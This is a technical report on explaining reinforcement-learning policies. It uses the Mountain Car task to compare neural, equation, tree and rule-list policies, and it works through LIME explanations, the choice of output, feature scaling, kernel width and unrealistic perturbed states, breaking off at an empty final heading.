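# Local post-hoc explanations of reinforcement learning policies, and the explainability of symbolic and neural policies

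## What a policy is and what it means to explain one action

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. It learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in each state the agent meets. In many applications the policy is a neural network, which may perform very well even though nobody can read from it the reason for any single action. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply such reasons. Some researchers leave the network as it is and construct an explanation of its actions afterwards. Others replace the network with a symbolic policy, which is an equation, a decision tree, a list of rules or a program. Whether symbolic policies are easier to explain depends on what "explain" means, which is easiest to define on a small task.

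### Mountain Car

An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. Andrew Moore introduced the task in a 1990 PhD thesis, and it is still a standard first test. The three-action version in the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, a page of documentation for the Gymnasium software library, has two state features: position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. At each step the agent chooses to push left (action 0), not to push (1) or to push right (2), and the car then moves as follows:

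velocity′ = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

position′ = position + velocity′

The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. An episode ends when the car reaches the flag at position 0.5, or after 200 steps. The engine changes the velocity by at most 0.001 per step, while the slope can reduce it by 0.0025, so driving straight at the flag fails. The car has to back up the left-hand slope first to gain speed.

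In the state with position −0.4 and velocity −0.02, the car is slightly to the right of the valley floor and rolling left. A sensible policy pushes left here, away from the flag, and someone watching might ask why. The reason follows from the equations of motion. If the car pushes right from now on, it turns back at a position of about −0.1 and never gets near the flag. If it pushes left until it stops and then pushes right, it clears the hill in one run.

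The reward is −1 for every step. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, so an episode of 120 steps has a return of −120. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ^*k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value function V(*s*) is the return to expect from state *s* if the agent follows its policy from there. The Q-value Q(*s*, *a*) is the return to expect if the agent takes action *a* first and follows its policy afterwards. Nothing in Mountain Car is random after the start (unless the policy itself is), so for any step short of the end

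Q(*s*, *a*) = −1 + γ V(*s*′),

where *s*′ is the state that the action leads to. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formulas, which average over the possible next states. They also define the advantage of an action, Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*): how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

Policies differ in what they compute. In a value-based method such as the deep Q-network (DQN), the network estimates a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. In a policy-based method such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), the network outputs action probabilities directly. An explanation of an action may therefore explain its Q-value, its probability or the agent's final choice, and these explanations can differ.

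### The same decision in a network, an equation, a tree and a rule list

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla et al., 2020) trained a small DQN on Mountain Car. To choose an action, the network multiplies position and velocity by 48 weights, adds 24 constants and sets any negative result to zero. It passes the 24 resulting numbers through another 1,152 weights to a layer of 48 units, which works in the same way. It then combines the outputs of those units into three Q-values, one for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest. The network has 1,419 adjustable numbers. It reached the flag in each of 100 test episodes, with a mean return of −154. Anyone can print all 1,419 numbers, but they would learn almost nothing from them about why the car goes left.

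An equation can do the same job. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, bred short formulas by repeated selection and recombination, in a version of the task where the push can take any strength between −1 and 1. Their simplest policy was

force = velocity.

When the velocity is −0.02, the force points left. This one-symbol policy got the car to the top of the hill. Somewhat longer equations got it there faster, with a median penalty (the negative of the discounted return) of 41.8. A neural network with two layers of ten units had a median penalty of 41.0, so on this task, at least, the readable equations did almost as well.

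*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning (2020)* gives the counterpart for three actions: push right if the velocity is above zero, push left if it is below zero, and choose at random if it is exactly zero. The paper calls this the optimal solution, which is probably too strong, because Hein and colleagues found faster equations than the one that follows the velocity, though in the version with a continuous force. As a decision tree, the policy is little more than one question, "is the velocity below zero?", with an action at the end of each branch.

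A rule list looks similar but works a little differently. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, define it as an ordered series of rules, each of which joins one or more threshold tests with "and" and names an action. The agent goes down the list and obeys the first rule whose tests all hold. If none holds, a fallback applies, typically action 0. In that format the velocity policy becomes:

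1. If velocity > 0, push right.
2. If velocity < 0, push left.
3. Otherwise, push left.

In an ordered list of rules, the twelfth rule applies only where none of the first eleven does, so a rule far down the list can't be understood by itself.

These examples flatter symbolic policies. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, fitted a tree with just two questions to a black-box Mountain Car policy. With *x* and *v* as rescaled position and velocity, the questions are:

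- Is |0.96 − 0.63/*x*² + 0.28/*v* − 0.22*xv*| at most 0.36? If not, push left.
- If so, is |1.39 − 0.28*x*² − 0.30*v*²| at most 0.53? If so, push right; if not, do not push.

The tree differs from the black box in about 8.1% of states and still gets the car to the flag in 99.8% of episodes. It fits on two lines, but few people could tell from reading it what the car will do at position −0.4. Ordinary trees with simple thresholds have the opposite problem, since each question is trivial but there can be a great many of them. When Dahlin and colleagues trained such trees to imitate their network, the trees matched it at depths of seven questions or more, by which point they had several hundred parameters. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* reports that its tree for swinging up and balancing a pole may be too large to interpret exactly, though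 a reader can still follow parts of it and see, for instance, that two of its branches mirror each other.

These policies differ in simulatability, a term from Zachary Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) renders Lipton's measure as the time a human needs to compute a model's output. A person can apply the velocity rule at a glance, while the two-question tree takes perhaps twenty steps of arithmetic and Dahlin and colleagues' network takes more than 1,300 multiplications. Simulatability is a matter of degree, and calling a policy "symbolic" does not establish how simulatable it is or whether its inputs mean anything to the reader. Kohler and colleagues note that a readable policy needs readable state features, so a tree that tests the brightness of single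 pixels does not help the reader.

### Kinds of explanation

A policy can be easy to follow in one state even when it is impossible to grasp as a whole. To get a near-optimal baseline for a two-action Mountain Car, *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies (2023)* divides each of the two features into 1,000 intervals and computes a Q-value for both actions in every cell. Anyone can look up a cell and see which action has the higher value, but the full table holds two million numbers, too many for a person to take in.

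Explanations are therefore divided into local ones, which account for the action in one state, and global ones, which account for the policy's behaviour in every state. *TREX (2026)* also divides them by when they arise, and describes the two distinctions together as the field's common scheme. An intrinsic explanation comes from the policy's own form, which its designers restricted to something people can follow. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models (2026)* counts small Q-tables, trees and rules as interpretable by design, and adds a middle group of learning algorithms with a built-in component that produces explanations during training.

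A third distinction is how much access a method needs to the policy. A model-agnostic method treats the policy as a black box and needs only its outputs for chosen inputs. A model-specific method works only for certain types of policy. For example, some methods trace gradients back through the layers of a neural network.

One object can fall under several of these categories. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) fits trees to the Q-values of a Mountain Car network, with a small linear formula at the end of each branch. Such a tree is post-hoc, since the network came first, and global, since it covers all states. It also yields local explanations, because each state leads to one formula whose weights explain the tree's prediction for that state. These weights describe the network only as far as the tree imitates it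 well.

Bekkemoen (2023) notes in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, that researchers often use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably and that no single definition is generally accepted. Following Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, Bekkemoen treats interpretability as passive and explainability as active. For Gilpin and colleagues, an explainable system must be able to justify its decisions, interact with people and withstand an audit. On that view, every explainable system is interpretable, but not the reverse. Kohler and colleagues equate interpretability with intrinsic explainability, which makes interpretability the narrower notion.

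From here on, this report uses "interpretable" and "explainable" much as Kohler and colleagues do. A policy is *interpretable* to the extent that a person can follow the policy itself, and *explainable* to the extent that a person can get an accurate account of what it does and why, whether from its own form or from a post-hoc method. A network may therefore be explainable without being interpretable, and anyone who claims that one policy is "more explainable" than another needs to state which kind of account they mean.

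### Three questions about one action

In the earlier example, the car is at position −0.4, rolling left at −0.02 and pushing left. "Why did it do that?" can mean at least three different things.

*Which features influenced this action?* For the velocity rule, the complete and exact answer is that velocity determined the action and position had no effect. The answer can't be read directly from the DQN, so a method has to estimate how much each feature contributed. Kohler and colleagues object that importance maps show that an input mattered but not why. Even when "velocity" is the correct answer, it does not tell the onlooker that the car needs a run-up.

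A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby state in which the policy would have acted differently. Under the velocity rule, the car would have pushed right at any velocity above zero, and changing its position would have made no difference. This kind of explanation suits someone who is asking why the car pushed left *rather than* right. For the network, someone has to search for a state that would change the action.

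*What does the agent expect to follow?* Here the DQN has the advantage over the velocity rule. The rule maps a velocity to a push and contains no prediction, so a human who knows the hill has to add the explanation about the run-up. The DQN outputs Q-values, which predict the total discounted reward after each push. Comparing the values for left and right shows which push it rates higher and by how much. These values are not step counts, because Dahlin and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.99, under which a 154-step episode is worth about −79. A Q-value is also only a total, so it doesn't show which states the car will pass through.

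So the policy that best shows which features mattered for an action doesn't show the action's consequences, and a list of feature weights, however accurate, is little help to a person who wants to know what happens next. Bekkemoen similarly notes that developers, domain experts and end users have different questions, and that an explanation that helps one group may be useless to another.

### Methods borrowed from classifiers

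The best-known tools for the question about features, LIME (Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) and SHAP (Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, 2017), come from outside reinforcement learning. Researchers first used both to explain classifiers, programs that assign an input to a category (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). In principle, they are simple to apply to policies, with the state as the input and the action as the category. LIME fits a simple model to the policy's outputs on perturbed copies of one state, while SHAP approximates each feature's Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders in which features can be revealed. Both are local, post-hoc and, in their basic forms, model-agnostic.

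A policy's action helps determine the next state, and its payoff may come many steps later, whereas a classifier's output does not affect its next input. In the example state, pushing left instead of right moves the car by only an extra 0.002 on the next step. The push makes sense only as part of a longer manoeuvre, which neither LIME nor SHAP represents when applied to a single state.

Saulières's survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, covers papers up to 2024. It counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences of steps. Among the works on single actions, it lists 13 that use SHAP and only 3 that use LIME, although it gives their subtotal as 15 rather than 16. The LIME papers include one on heating and ventilation control and one on defence against computer intrusions.

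The survey lists 32 works on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an action but apply only where the state is an image. Another 5 works use counterfactual states, and 31 explain an action by its expected outcomes. Among symbolic methods, 54 works learn an understandable policy directly and 34 fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one. Trees are the most common surrogate, with 17 works. Equations are rare in both groups, with 4 works in the first and 2 in the second.

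These counts cover publications, so they leave out practitioners who run LIME on a controller without writing a paper. They do show that there is little evidence to guide the choice of a method, since only 55 of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely in the field compare their explanations with those of another method.

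## Fitting a LIME explanation to one action

Only a few of the studies in Saulières's survey use LIME, but it is the easiest local method to check by hand because its core is an ordinary linear regression. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly near one input, which for a policy is a state.

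### The procedure

1. Pick the state *s* whose action needs explaining.
2. Pick the output *f* to explain. It has to be a single number, such as the probability of the action.
3. Perturb the state: make *K* copies of it and change their features at random.
4. Query the policy on every copy and record the output.
5. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from *s*.
6. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using the weights and a penalty on the coefficients.
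7. Read the coefficients, one for each feature.

The policy receives each copy as if it were a real state, and the environment never runs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many later variants of LIME by the stage of the procedure they change.

Step 6 chooses the constant *b* and the coefficients *w*ⱼ that minimise

Σₖ πₖ [*f*(*z*ₖ) − *b* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *x*ⱼ(*z*ₖ)]² + λ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

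where

- *z*ₖ is the *k*-th altered copy of the state, with *k* running from 1 to *K*;
- *f*(*z*ₖ) is the policy's output for that copy;
- *x*ⱼ(*z*ₖ) is the *j*-th input to the linear model, usually the value of feature *j* in that copy, raw or rescaled;
- *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of that input, and *b* is the constant term;
- πₖ is the weight of the copy, exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from *s* and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls;
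- λ is the strength of the penalty.

The first sum measures the linear model's error in predicting the policy's outputs, giving nearby copies the most weight. The second penalizes large coefficients. With λ = 0, the procedure is weighted least squares.

The public LIME software uses this penalty, which differs from the original one. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted sparse explanations, so they set a hard limit on the number of features with a non-zero coefficient. They chose those features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted the coefficients of the chosen features by least squares. According to the LIME documentation, the package uses ridge regression by default, which shrinks coefficients without removing any, and separately caps the explanation at ten features. Mountain Car has only two features, so the cap has no effect.

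Each copy requires one query to the policy, and the package makes 5,000 copies by default. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction with that many copies for a model of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for each explanation of a large image network. Fewer copies may be enough. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved a bound on the number of samples that a simplified LIME needs, which grows a little faster than the number of features. In their experiments, on data with up to 15 features, about 100 samples brought the explanations close to their limiting values. An output that changes smoothly also needs fewer samples than one that jumps.

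### Which output to explain

Step 2 looks like a formality, but it determines which question the coefficients answer.

The simplest output is the action label: 1 if the policy takes the action being explained, 0 if it takes any other. Ribeiro and colleagues allow for such a yes-or-no output, and every policy can supply it, including a tree or a rule list that computes no scores. The coefficients then show which changes to the state tend to make the agent do something else, but the label doesn't show how close the decision was. If the policy takes the same action in every copy, all the coefficients are zero, even if the policy depends heavily on the features a little further from the original state. Fitting the action's number (0, 1 or 2) directly is also possible, but it treats "do not push" as halfway between left and right. That ordering makes sense in Mountain Car but not in a game where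 the actions are "jump", "shoot" and "open door".

For a policy trained with PPO, fitting the probability of the chosen action shows what makes that action more or less likely relative to all the alternatives combined. When the policy is nearly certain, however, probabilities change little. A change of state that takes an action from 99.9% to 99% cuts its odds tenfold but lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, so the coefficients will be very small. A DQN that always takes the action with the highest Q-value gives every action a probability of 0 or 1. Other probabilities could be computed from the Q-values, but they would depend on a scaling constant that the agent never uses.

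Many policies compute a score for each action and take the action with the highest score, so their decisions depend on how the scores compare rather than on any single score. Suppose a policy's score for pushing right contains the term 8*v*, where *v* is the velocity. Adding 100*v* to the scores of all the actions would change none of the policy's decisions, but the velocity coefficient for pushing right would rise from 8 to 108. Subtracting 10*v* from all the scores would also leave the decisions unchanged but make the coefficient negative, so explanations of a single score can be opposite for two policies that behave identically in every state.

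Q-values have the same weakness in a milder form. A Q-value has a definite meaning, the agent's predicted return, so the explanation's coefficients show what makes that prediction rise or fall. But a single push barely changes the car's velocity, so the Q-values for left and right are usually close together, and both rise as the car gets closer to success. An explanation of Q(*s*, right) therefore mostly describes how promising the state is, rather than the action. Subtracting V(*s*) before fitting the explanation removes this shared part and leaves the advantage.

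A margin is the difference between the scores or Q-values of two actions, and it can be used to explain why a policy chose one action *rather than* the other. It is positive where the policy prefers the first action, zero where the two tie, and unaffected by anything that raises both equally. If a policy turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities gives the same margin. Someone has to choose the alternative action, and each alternative needs its own explanation. The runner-up is a sensible default. For a choice among a few actions, the margin is probably the best output to explain when the policy makes one available.

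Where the action is a quantity, such as the strength of a push, *f* can be the quantity itself. For the policy "force = velocity", LIME returns 1 for velocity and 0 for position. An action with several dimensions needs a separate fit for each dimension. In *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) explained an agent that divides a radar's time among up to five targets, using a state of 16 numbers. They used 10,000 copies for each explanation. The most important feature for the time given to a target was that target's tracking cost one step earlier, a measure of how uncertain its position was. The other targets' costs also mattered, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence that the agent weighs the targets against one another. To explain why target 3 got more time than target 2, it would be better to fit the difference between the two times.

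None of these choices requires new queries to the policy. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the explanation of a sum of outputs equals the sum of their explanations, so the coefficients for the margin between two scores are the first score's coefficients minus the second's. This requires both fits to use the same perturbed copies and the same features.

### A worked example

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a linear policy for the three-action Mountain Car. They obtained their linear policies by fitting regressions to the actions of trained neural networks. With *p* for position and *v* for velocity, the policy computes three scores:

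*y*₀ = 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575 (push left)

*y*₁ = −0.205*p* + 22.592*v* − 0.630 (do not push)

*y*₂ = −0.763*p* + 8.237*v* + 0.054 (push right)

The car takes the action with the highest score. This is a good test of LIME because anyone can read the policy directly and check LIME's explanation against it.

At *p* = −0.5 and *v* = 0.01, the car is near the valley floor and rolling right. The scores are about −0.218, −0.302 and 0.518, so the policy pushes right, and pushing left is the runner-up. The margin between them is

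*y*₂ − *y*₀ = −1.732*p* + 39.067*v* − 0.521,

which comes to 0.736 in this state.

When fitted to this margin without a penalty, LIME returns coefficients of −1.732 for position and 39.067 for velocity. These coefficients fit every copy exactly, so no others can fit better, regardless of the copies' weights or distance. Three copies that do not lie on one straight line are enough to determine the coefficients.

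Fitting to the action label gives different coefficients. Suppose the copies come from a normal distribution centred on the state, with a standard deviation of one tenth of each feature's range (0.18 for position and 0.014 for velocity), and all count equally. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with many samples, each coefficient then approaches the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the feature's variance. The policy pushes right in about 88% of these copies, and the coefficients for "pushes right" are about −0.56 for position and 12.5 for velocity. The linear model explains only about 38% of the variance in the label, because a linear function cannot match a jump from 0 to 1. Halving both standard deviations shrinks the coefficients to −0.14 and 3.2, because fewer copies reach the states where the policy pushes left.

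The following table gives the coefficients for several outputs in the same state. The last two columns show each coefficient multiplied by the full range of its feature, 1.8 for position and 0.14 for velocity. Applying the softmax to the three scores gives a 52% probability of pushing right. The coefficients for this probability are for a very small neighbourhood.

| Output | Position | Velocity | Position, full range | Velocity, full range |
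|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, right over left | −1.732 | 39.067 | −3.12 | 5.47 |
| Margin, right over no push | −0.558 | −14.355 | −1.00 | −2.01 |
| Score for right | −0.763 | 8.237 | −1.37 | 1.15 |
| Probability of right | −0.29 | 3.4 | −0.53 | 0.47 |
| Label "pushes right" | −0.56 | 12.5 | −1.00 | 1.75 |

Velocity's weight has opposite signs in the two margins. A faster roll to the right favours pushing right over pushing left, but not pushing over pushing right. At this position, the policy does stop pushing once the velocity passes about 0.067. Someone who reports that "velocity supported the action" has chosen the comparison with pushing left without saying so. The feature ranking also depends on which output is explained. Over the full ranges, velocity ranks first for both margins and the label, while position ranks first for the score and the probability.

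### Putting features on a common scale

In the first margin, velocity's coefficient is about 23 times position's, but this ratio depends on the units and doesn't measure how much more velocity matters. The velocity coefficient, 39.067, is the change in the margin for one whole unit of velocity, which is seven times the width of the velocity range. If the software recorded velocity in hundredths of a unit, the coefficient would be 0.39, well below position's 1.73. The LIME project's roadmap lists differing scales as an obvious obstacle to interpreting explanations of numerical outputs.

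A ranking therefore needs a scale for each feature. Over the full ranges, velocity ranks first, with 5.47 against 3.12 for position. If position varies by about 0.1 and velocity by only 0.004 in the states of interest, position ranks first, with 0.173 against 0.156 for velocity. Both rankings are correct. The first compares the largest changes possible in the task, and the second compares changes typical near this state. If an explanation ranks features without stating the scale, the reader cannot tell which comparison it makes.

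The features also have to be scaled before the penalty is applied. With raw features, a penalty of λ = 1 and 5,000 copies from the neighbourhood used for the label, ridge regression would return about 19.3 for velocity, half the true value, and −1.72 for position, which is almost right. The velocity coefficient would shrink much more because velocity's raw values are so small. The source code of the LIME package avoids this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation in a reference table. When the features are not binned, each coefficient is therefore a slope per standard deviation, and dividing it by that feature's standard deviation recovers the raw slope.

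A classifier usually comes with a table of training data that can serve as this reference, but a policy does not. Lu and colleagues ran their trained agent and logged the states it visited, which is a reasonable substitute.

### What the standard code does by default

By default, the standard code for tables of numbers doesn't fit the linear model to the features themselves. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) work out what it computes in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The code first divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the reference data. For each copy, it picks a random bin for every feature and then a value inside that bin. Each input *x*ⱼ to the linear model is now 1 if the copy falls in the same bin as the original state for that feature, and 0 otherwise.

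For a linear output, again without a penalty and with many samples, Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's coefficient for a feature is the true coefficient multiplied by a bin factor. This factor is the feature's mean in the state's own bin minus the average of its means in the other bins.

This example explains the margin of right over left and assumes that the reference states are spread evenly over both ranges. Position −0.5 falls in the bin from −0.75 to −0.30, which has a mean of −0.525. The means of the other bins average −0.225. Subtracting this average from −0.525 gives a factor of −0.3, so the coefficient is −1.732 × −0.3 = +0.52. Velocity 0.01 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.035, which has a factor of about 0.023 and a coefficient of +0.91.

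Position now has a positive coefficient, although its slope is negative. Both are correct because they measure different effects. The slope means that moving slightly right lowers the margin, while the bin coefficient means that being in this bin, rather than elsewhere in the valley, raises it. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that discretisation loses the obvious link with the gradient.

The bins have other odd effects:

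- All states in the same pair of bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. A car at velocity 0.001 and one at 0.034 are indistinguishable, but between 0.001 and −0.001 the velocity coefficient flips from +0.91 to −0.91.
- Ten bins, which the package offers as an option, give +0.52 for position and +0.30 for velocity, so the ranking reverses.
- With five bins, velocity 0.01 falls in the middle one. Its factor is zero, and velocity vanishes from the explanation of a policy that depends on it heavily. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate the same cancellation in an experiment with ten features.

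A bin such as "velocity between 0 and 0.035" is easier to understand than a slope, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME with bins still ignores features that the model doesn't use. For a controller with continuous features, though, an engineer usually wants slopes, which the setting `discretize_continuous=False` provides. The user should then also set `sample_around_instance=True`, because otherwise the copies centre on the average of the reference data and not on the state.

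Several other defaults suit classifiers better than policies. By default, the package explains label 1, which in Mountain Car is "do not push", whatever action the car took. Requesting the top label instead explains the most probable action, which a randomised policy may not have taken. In classification mode, the code rejects a policy that returns only an action number, but accepts Q-values in place of probabilities with only a warning. In regression mode, the policy should return one number for each state. If it returns three Q-values, the code keeps the first without a warning and so explains "push left". It is safest to use regression mode with a short function that returns the chosen output, such as the margin, as one number.

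### What the coefficients mean

In the worked example, the velocity coefficient means that an extra 0.01 of velocity raises the policy's preference for right over left by 0.39, near this state and with position fixed. If the scores feed a softmax, this increase multiplies the odds of right against left by about 1.5. The coefficient doesn't show that more speed helps the car or makes it arrive sooner.

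The coefficient is also a slope, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.736 margin is due to velocity. That depends on the state chosen for comparison. Velocity contributes +0.39 compared with a car at rest in the same place, but −0.39 compared with a car rolling right at 0.02.

Because this policy is linear everywhere, the slope also shows where the decision would flip. Pushing left overtakes pushing right once the velocity drops by 0.0188, to about −0.009. For a neural policy, the same calculation works only if the linear model stays accurate up to that point, which a good fit close to the state does not guarantee.

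The negative position coefficient is not evidence that the agent is trying to stay on the left. LIME's objective does not include the reward, the flag or the slope of the hill, so two agents trained for different purposes get the same explanation if their outputs agree near the state. Q-values are a partial exception because they are predictions of reward, but even then the coefficients describe what the agent predicts, which may be wrong.

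A LIME explanation also does not show whether the action was a good one. If we swap the linear policy's scores for left and right, the car brakes whenever it should be building up speed and never leaves the valley. The coefficients for the margin of right over left become +1.732 and −39.067, and the fit is still perfect.

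## Choosing the nearby states and the form of the surrogate

LIME returned the same coefficients for the margin of the linear Mountain Car policy whichever perturbed copies of the state it used, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. Most policies are nonlinear, and for them the choice of copies can change the size of a coefficient and even its sign, so a LIME explanation depends on the chosen neighbourhood as well as the policy.

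### How the width of the neighbourhood sets the slope

Take the rule "push right if the velocity is above zero" and a car rolling right at *v*₀ = 0.01. The output *f* is 1 where the rule pushes right and 0 elsewhere. Let the copies' velocities follow a normal distribution around *v*₀ with standard deviation *h*, the width of the neighbourhood, and give all copies equal weight. With many copies and no penalty, the fitted slope is the covariance of velocity and output, divided by *h*². Since *f* is zero below the threshold, the covariance is

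∫₀^∞ (*v* − *v*₀) *p*(*v*) d*v* = *h*² *p*(0),

where *p* is the bell curve of the copies. (The derivative of *p* is −(*v* − *v*₀)*p*(*v*)/*h*², which makes the integral easy.) Dividing by *h*² leaves

slope = *p*(0) = φ(*v*₀/*h*) / *h*,

where φ(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density. The velocity coefficient is simply the density of copies at the threshold. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for a slightly faster car.

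| Width *h* | Copies that push right | Coefficient at velocity 0.01 | Coefficient at velocity 0.0135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | over 99.99% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.005 | 97.7% | 10.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 84.1% | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| 0.05 | 57.9% | 7.8 | 7.7 |

The coefficient is largest when *h* equals the distance to the threshold and shrinks as *h* moves away from that value. At a width of 0.002, all 5,000 copies will almost certainly push right, so LIME gives a weight of zero to the only feature the rule uses. Each coefficient is correct for its width. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the fitted slope equals the policy's gradient averaged over the neighbourhood. This rule's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the average depends only on how many copies land near the jump.

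One step of the game can change the velocity by up to 0.0035, the difference between the last two columns. At a width of 0.01, the coefficient may therefore drop by a third in one step even though the rule stays the same, while at 0.05 it hardly changes. For functions with a bounded gradient, Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how fast explanations can change between neighbouring states, and this limit doubles when the width halves.

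The kernel width can also change a coefficient's sign. Suppose a policy pushes right at every velocity above zero except between 0.02 and 0.03. For a car at 0.018, the velocity coefficient is about −69 at a width of 0.005 because a little more speed would stop the policy pushing right. At a width of 0.05 it is about +7, because the policy generally pushes right at higher velocities. Garreau and von Luxburg observed such reversals with LIME's standard binned features in a model of wine data. They recommend wide kernels to avoid the range of widths where coefficients vanish or behave erratically. But a very wide kernel gives every copy nearly the same weight, so the explanation is no longer very local.

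### Setting the kernel width

In practice, two settings determine *h*: the standard deviation τ of the copies and the kernel width σ. The kernel's weights form a bell curve too, and multiplying one bell curve by another gives a third, so the result matches an unweighted neighbourhood whose width satisfies

1/*h*² = 1/τ² + 2/σ².

If τ is 0.05, a kernel width σ of about 0.0144 gives *h* = 0.01. However wide the kernel is, *h* cannot exceed τ.

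A narrow kernel also wastes copies. In this example, 5,000 weighted copies are equivalent to only about 1,400 equally weighted ones. If the policy had 16 features and LIME narrowed all of them by the same factor, nearly all the weight would fall on one or two copies. It is better to draw the copies close to the state from the start. A variant called GLIME does this, and it fitted better than standard LIME on all eight data sets compared in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026). Some of that gain may arise only because a smaller region is easier to fit.

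*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) automates the choice of kernel width. The user sets a target for R², the share of the output's variance that the line explains, and a search finds the widest kernel that meets it. A narrow kernel improves the fit because a smooth function is closer to a straight line over a small region, while a wide one makes the coefficients vary less between runs. In a test on a model of death risk, with a target of 0.9, an extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The search chose different widths for these two people, which may explain part of the difference.

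The method assumes a differentiable function. An action label changes abruptly, and no straight line fitted across that change reaches an R² of 0.9 at any width, so the search cannot find a suitable width. The margin between two actions is usually smoother and suits the method better.

Visani and colleagues also argue against LIME's default ridge penalty. Statisticians use it to cope with noisy data, but LIME's data contain no noise because they come from the model. With a narrow kernel, the sample weights become so small that the penalty dominates the fit.

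The right width, *h*, depends on what the reader wants to ask. If the reader wants to know whether the car would have done the same at a slightly lower speed, *h* should be about as large as that change in speed. Whoever produces the explanation should state the width, check that the copies include more than one action, and repeat the fit at half and at twice the width. If a coefficient changes sign between these fits, a single coefficient is the wrong summary.

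### States that cannot occur

The copies should also be states that the agent could meet. In many control tasks, the state gives a pendulum's angle as its cosine and sine, whose squares always add up to 1. If LIME perturbs the two separately, almost every copy matches no possible angle. The standard code does perturb features separately, and Garreau and von Luxburg note that the copies don't preserve even a strong correlation in the reference data.

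A neural policy still returns an action for an impossible state, but training never constrained that action. Two networks that behave identically in every reachable state can therefore get different explanations. Equations and trees have the same problem, although a reader can see what action they give in such states.

If the underlying physical quantities are known, the cleanest remedy is to perturb them and recompute the features. For the pendulum, this means perturbing the angle and recomputing its cosine and sine.

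Another remedy is to run the policy, log the states it visits and fit the surrogate only to logged states near the one in question. All of these states are possible, but there may be few of them near a rare event such as a crash, which is often what people most want explained. It is also hard to separate the effects of features that always change together in the log. DLIME, a variant of LIME, gives some idea of the trade-off because it fits its linear model only to real data points from the same cluster. In tests by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, its explanations never varied between runs, but its R² ranged from 0.26 to 0.76. It fitted better than standard LIME on four data sets and worse on the other four.

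A compromise is to draw new copies from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the logged states. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem about averaged gradients also holds for correlated copies. For the velocity rule, position still gets a coefficient of zero, however closely the two features are related in the log. The compromise works for roughly linear relations between features, but not for a curved one such as the pendulum's.

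Some agents receive several recent observations stacked together. Suppose a Mountain Car agent sees only its last two positions and pushes right if the newer one is larger. If LIME perturbs each position separately with a standard deviation of 0.18, about 78% of the copies imply a speed above the game's maximum of 0.07. The two positions also get equal and opposite coefficients, and the reader has to recognise that their difference represents velocity. Perturbing position and velocity and then rebuilding the stack helps here too.

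If the policy has an internal memory, its action depends on both that memory and the current observation. Holding the memory fixed and perturbing only the current observation shows what in that observation affected the action, given everything the agent had already seen. To study the influence of an earlier observation, we have to change it and replay the sequence through the network. But the agent might have acted differently after the change, and then the recorded later observations would no longer match what it would have seen.

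### Learning the relations between features

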